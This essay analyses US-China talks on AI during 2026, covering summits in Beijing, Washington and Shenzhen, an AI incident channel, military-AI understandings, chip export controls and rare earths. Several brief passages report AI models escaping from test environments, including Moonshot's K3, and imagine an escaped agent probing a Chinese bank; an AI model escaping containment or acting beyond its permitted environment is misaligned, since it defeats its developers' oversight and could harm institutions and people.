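When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement four days after the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals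 and terrorists. Trump was less definite and told Fox News that it was hard to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders discussed chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then that it did and that "something could happen". During the visit, news came out that Washington had cleared H200 sales to some Chinese companies. The clearance probably wasn't what persuaded Beijing to talk about AI, since Beijing agreed to talk while it kept blocking the H200s.

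Trump said China had turned down the chips because it wanted to develop its own. Fudan University's analysis instead attributes the refusal to the American conditions. From Beijing's point of view, paying Washington a share of the price and sending every chip through an American laboratory could mean accepting American authority over the supply chain. China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, according to the analysis. This is the closest thing to a Chinese demand on chips in 2026, although it comes from a university rather than the government. It is a problem for anyone who wants to attach safety rules to chips, because a licence that also required tests for dangerous abilities would give Washington more authority over Chinese companies than the terms Beijing was already refusing.

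### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they began after about four months. On 20 September he discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York during a round of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

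After Xi's state visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is to take place in or before November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

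Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had argued in May for such a channel because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began probing a Chinese bank, a quick call could stop Beijing from retaliating. Both countries benefit from the channel whatever happens to chip sales, which may be why they could agree on it without exchanging concessions.

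Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of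 AI and would not allow it.

Bessent described a second understanding a day later. He said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement because it would cover conventional weapons too. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work, and "major" could exclude most uses of drones.

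The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Xinhua readout, in which Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, a phrase China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already quoted from him in August. The readout does not mention guardrails, military decisions or chips. It records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", without specifying whether the plan will cover AI.

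Bessent may have accurately reported a private understanding, and Xi's words are compatible with it. But China has not publicly confirmed the military commitment, so if China later broke it, the United States could not point to a Chinese text.

### Whether the controls made a difference

The United States and China have held AI talks, and gone without them, under both tight and loose controls. Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks in November 2023, a month after Washington barred the A800 and H800. The two countries held no AI talks in 2025, either while the Diffusion Rule was pending or after Washington approved the H20. Their leaders agreed to resume talks in May 2026, four months after the H200 rule loosened the controls, and officials discussed AI in September. The leaders discussed it again in November, days after the rental rule tightened the controls. Five meetings are too few to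 measure an effect, but they show that Beijing will talk about AI safety without new restrictions and will keep talking after Washington imposes them.

The Townhall column, however, argues that Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage" and that Washington now has some leverage. But controls on chip sales were stricter at the time of Geneva than at the Beijing summit two years later. If American leverage grew in between, the increase must have come from something else, such as the new abilities of American models.

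Bessent made roughly that argument in May, saying that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" and that China wanted to talk about guardrails because of that lead. Export controls could have helped indirectly by preserving the lead. But if Beijing feared American models, it would probably have asked for limits on them, and Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen contain no such request. McGuire's account of China's long-standing interest in a dialogue also suggests that Beijing needed little persuading.

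Chinese commentators give the opposite explanation. According to Asia Times, they believed that Washington had asked for the September AI talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side's explanation flatters its own country. Washington's change of mind within weeks of the Mythos announcement, after it had shown little interest in 2025, is better documented.

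The record also fits poorly with the view that denial destroys influence. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) predicted on 13 November that tighter controls would not end the dialogue. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thought the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had ended the remaining hopes, but the leaders discussed AI six days after MacCarthy's prediction. MacCarthy had also expected technical talks before the summit, but the Xinhua readout mentions none, so it's unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place.

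Denial may still have affected what the talks could achieve. At Geneva, it gave the Chinese delegation something to argue about besides safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another expert Concordia AI quotes, says that China will not accept review or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". An American negotiator who proposes a common test for dangerous models has to overcome Chinese suspicion that the test is another restriction.

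Talks can also restore some of the visibility a supplier loses when it stops selling. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue was how Washington learned what China was doing in AI and where it was failing. She also mentioned exploiting Chinese vulnerabilities, and such remarks are unlikely to encourage Chinese officials to be frank.

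### Incidents, the truce and leaders' politics

Several other causes fit the timing of the talks better than the chip rules do. Mythos best explains why the two governments agreed in spring 2026 to resume their dialogue. Models escaping from test environments can't explain that, because Moonshot's K3 escaped only in August and the American cases became widely known even later. These escapes could help explain why the September agreement concerned incidents. By then, prominent people in technology and politics had also spent weeks calling for stricter rules on AI.

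Trade negotiators handled much of the AI diplomacy, so the talks depended on the trade truce. In September the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the AI channel alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, coal purchases, controls on fentanyl ingredients and military crisis communications. In such a package, an AI dialogue is an easy way to show goodwill without either leader having to define its terms.

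Both presidents also wanted their meetings to look successful. Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen and welcomed him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states and was much easier to reach than one on AI or chips. Cancelling the meeting over the rental rule would have spoiled Xi's own summit, so his decision to go ahead is only modest evidence that the rule did no harm.

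Washington restricted chips just before a meeting about AI, but the timing had little to do with the talks either. MacCarthy attributes the tightening to the Nvidia scandal, which revived support for controls among both Republicans and Democrats. Bessent said afterwards that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. This was meant to reassure, but it also means Washington was not using the new restriction to seek concessions on safety.

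### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China can also withhold goods. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in motors, electronics and weapons. The restrictions cut supplies to the United States and other countries.

Washington has bargained hard to restore rare-earth supplies. It traded software licences for magnets in July 2025 and reached a wider deal that autumn. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and to end retaliation against American chip companies. Yet almost eleven months later, after the September summit, the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", and the dispute remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

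China's control of rare earths weakens American leverage over AI safety. Washington has a more urgent reason to trade technology concessions for rare earths than for safety commitments, because car factories stop within weeks without magnets, while the lack of a safety framework doesn't halt production. Beijing can also restrict rare earths to punish new chip controls without leaving the AI talks. This leverage has limits, since the November rule went ahead anyway.

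The dispute also suggests that the AI promises deserve limited trust. The two governments disagreed about whether enough rare earths had arrived, even though customs officials can weigh the shipments. Disagreements over a "minimum guardrail" would be harder to settle because nobody has written down what would count as breaking one.

### What the talks are supposed to achieve

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical knowledge. Officials from both countries would compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and how they make models behave as users intend. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to abandon open-weight releases. They reject a "transactional quid pro quo", such as giving China better chips in return for restricting its open models. They also ask Washington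 not to use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, since the chip controls already have that purpose.

McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks too, but to maximize pressure. Singer also rejects trading chips for safety, and thinks talks can work better than in 2024 because China now invests more in testing for extreme risks. Sheehan's objection to half-hearted concessions also weighs against such a trade. These writers disagree about whether the controls are wise, but none of them would let a negotiator offer chips for safety commitments. If Washington follows their advice, the talks can't produce that trade, however scarce chips become.

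The analyst Paul Triolo wanted more from the dialogue, including agreed red lines on AI in cyberattacks, biological weapons, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase cannot deliver that much, and that red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The September channel is a crisis mechanism of the kind Triolo proposed, but it lacks red lines to define when officials should use it.

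Jeffrey Prescott was much harsher about the September summit, suggesting in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment's *Emissary* blog that people may remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which Washington, Beijing and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action". The undefined channel and the vaguer remarks in November support his complaint. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw more value in the summit, telling the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could help keep the relationship stable. Both judgements can be right, because Wang was talking about preventing a crisis between governments and Prescott about making AI safer.

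### Promises by governments and practices in laboratories

None of the announced commitments requires a laboratory to do anything. The nuclear and military understandings concern armed forces, and the dialogue involves officials. The incident channel comes closest to involving laboratories, because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and the company usually learns of them first. President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, and Chinese regulations already require some incident reporting. Both governments could therefore send useful warnings through the channel, but neither has promised the other to report, for instance, a model that escapes during testing.

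Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists would directly affect laboratories if the governments acted on it, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a month after the Beijing summit, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro six weeks after the Washington summit. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China on such releases, because Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington also encourages American developers to publish open models. The talks therefore leave out the release decisions that matter most for Bessent's aim.

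Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro is the clearest change by a Chinese laboratory during these months. The company announced it four weeks after the September summit, too soon for the summit to have caused it.

Influence may run in the other direction, from laboratories to diplomats. Singer expected better talks in 2026 mainly because China was doing more work on safety, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. In September Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua University, also saw the two countries beginning to agree that AI safety is important, and cited laboratory leaders on both sides. Chinese researchers did this safety work while the controls were in force, and it gave the two governments something technical to compare.
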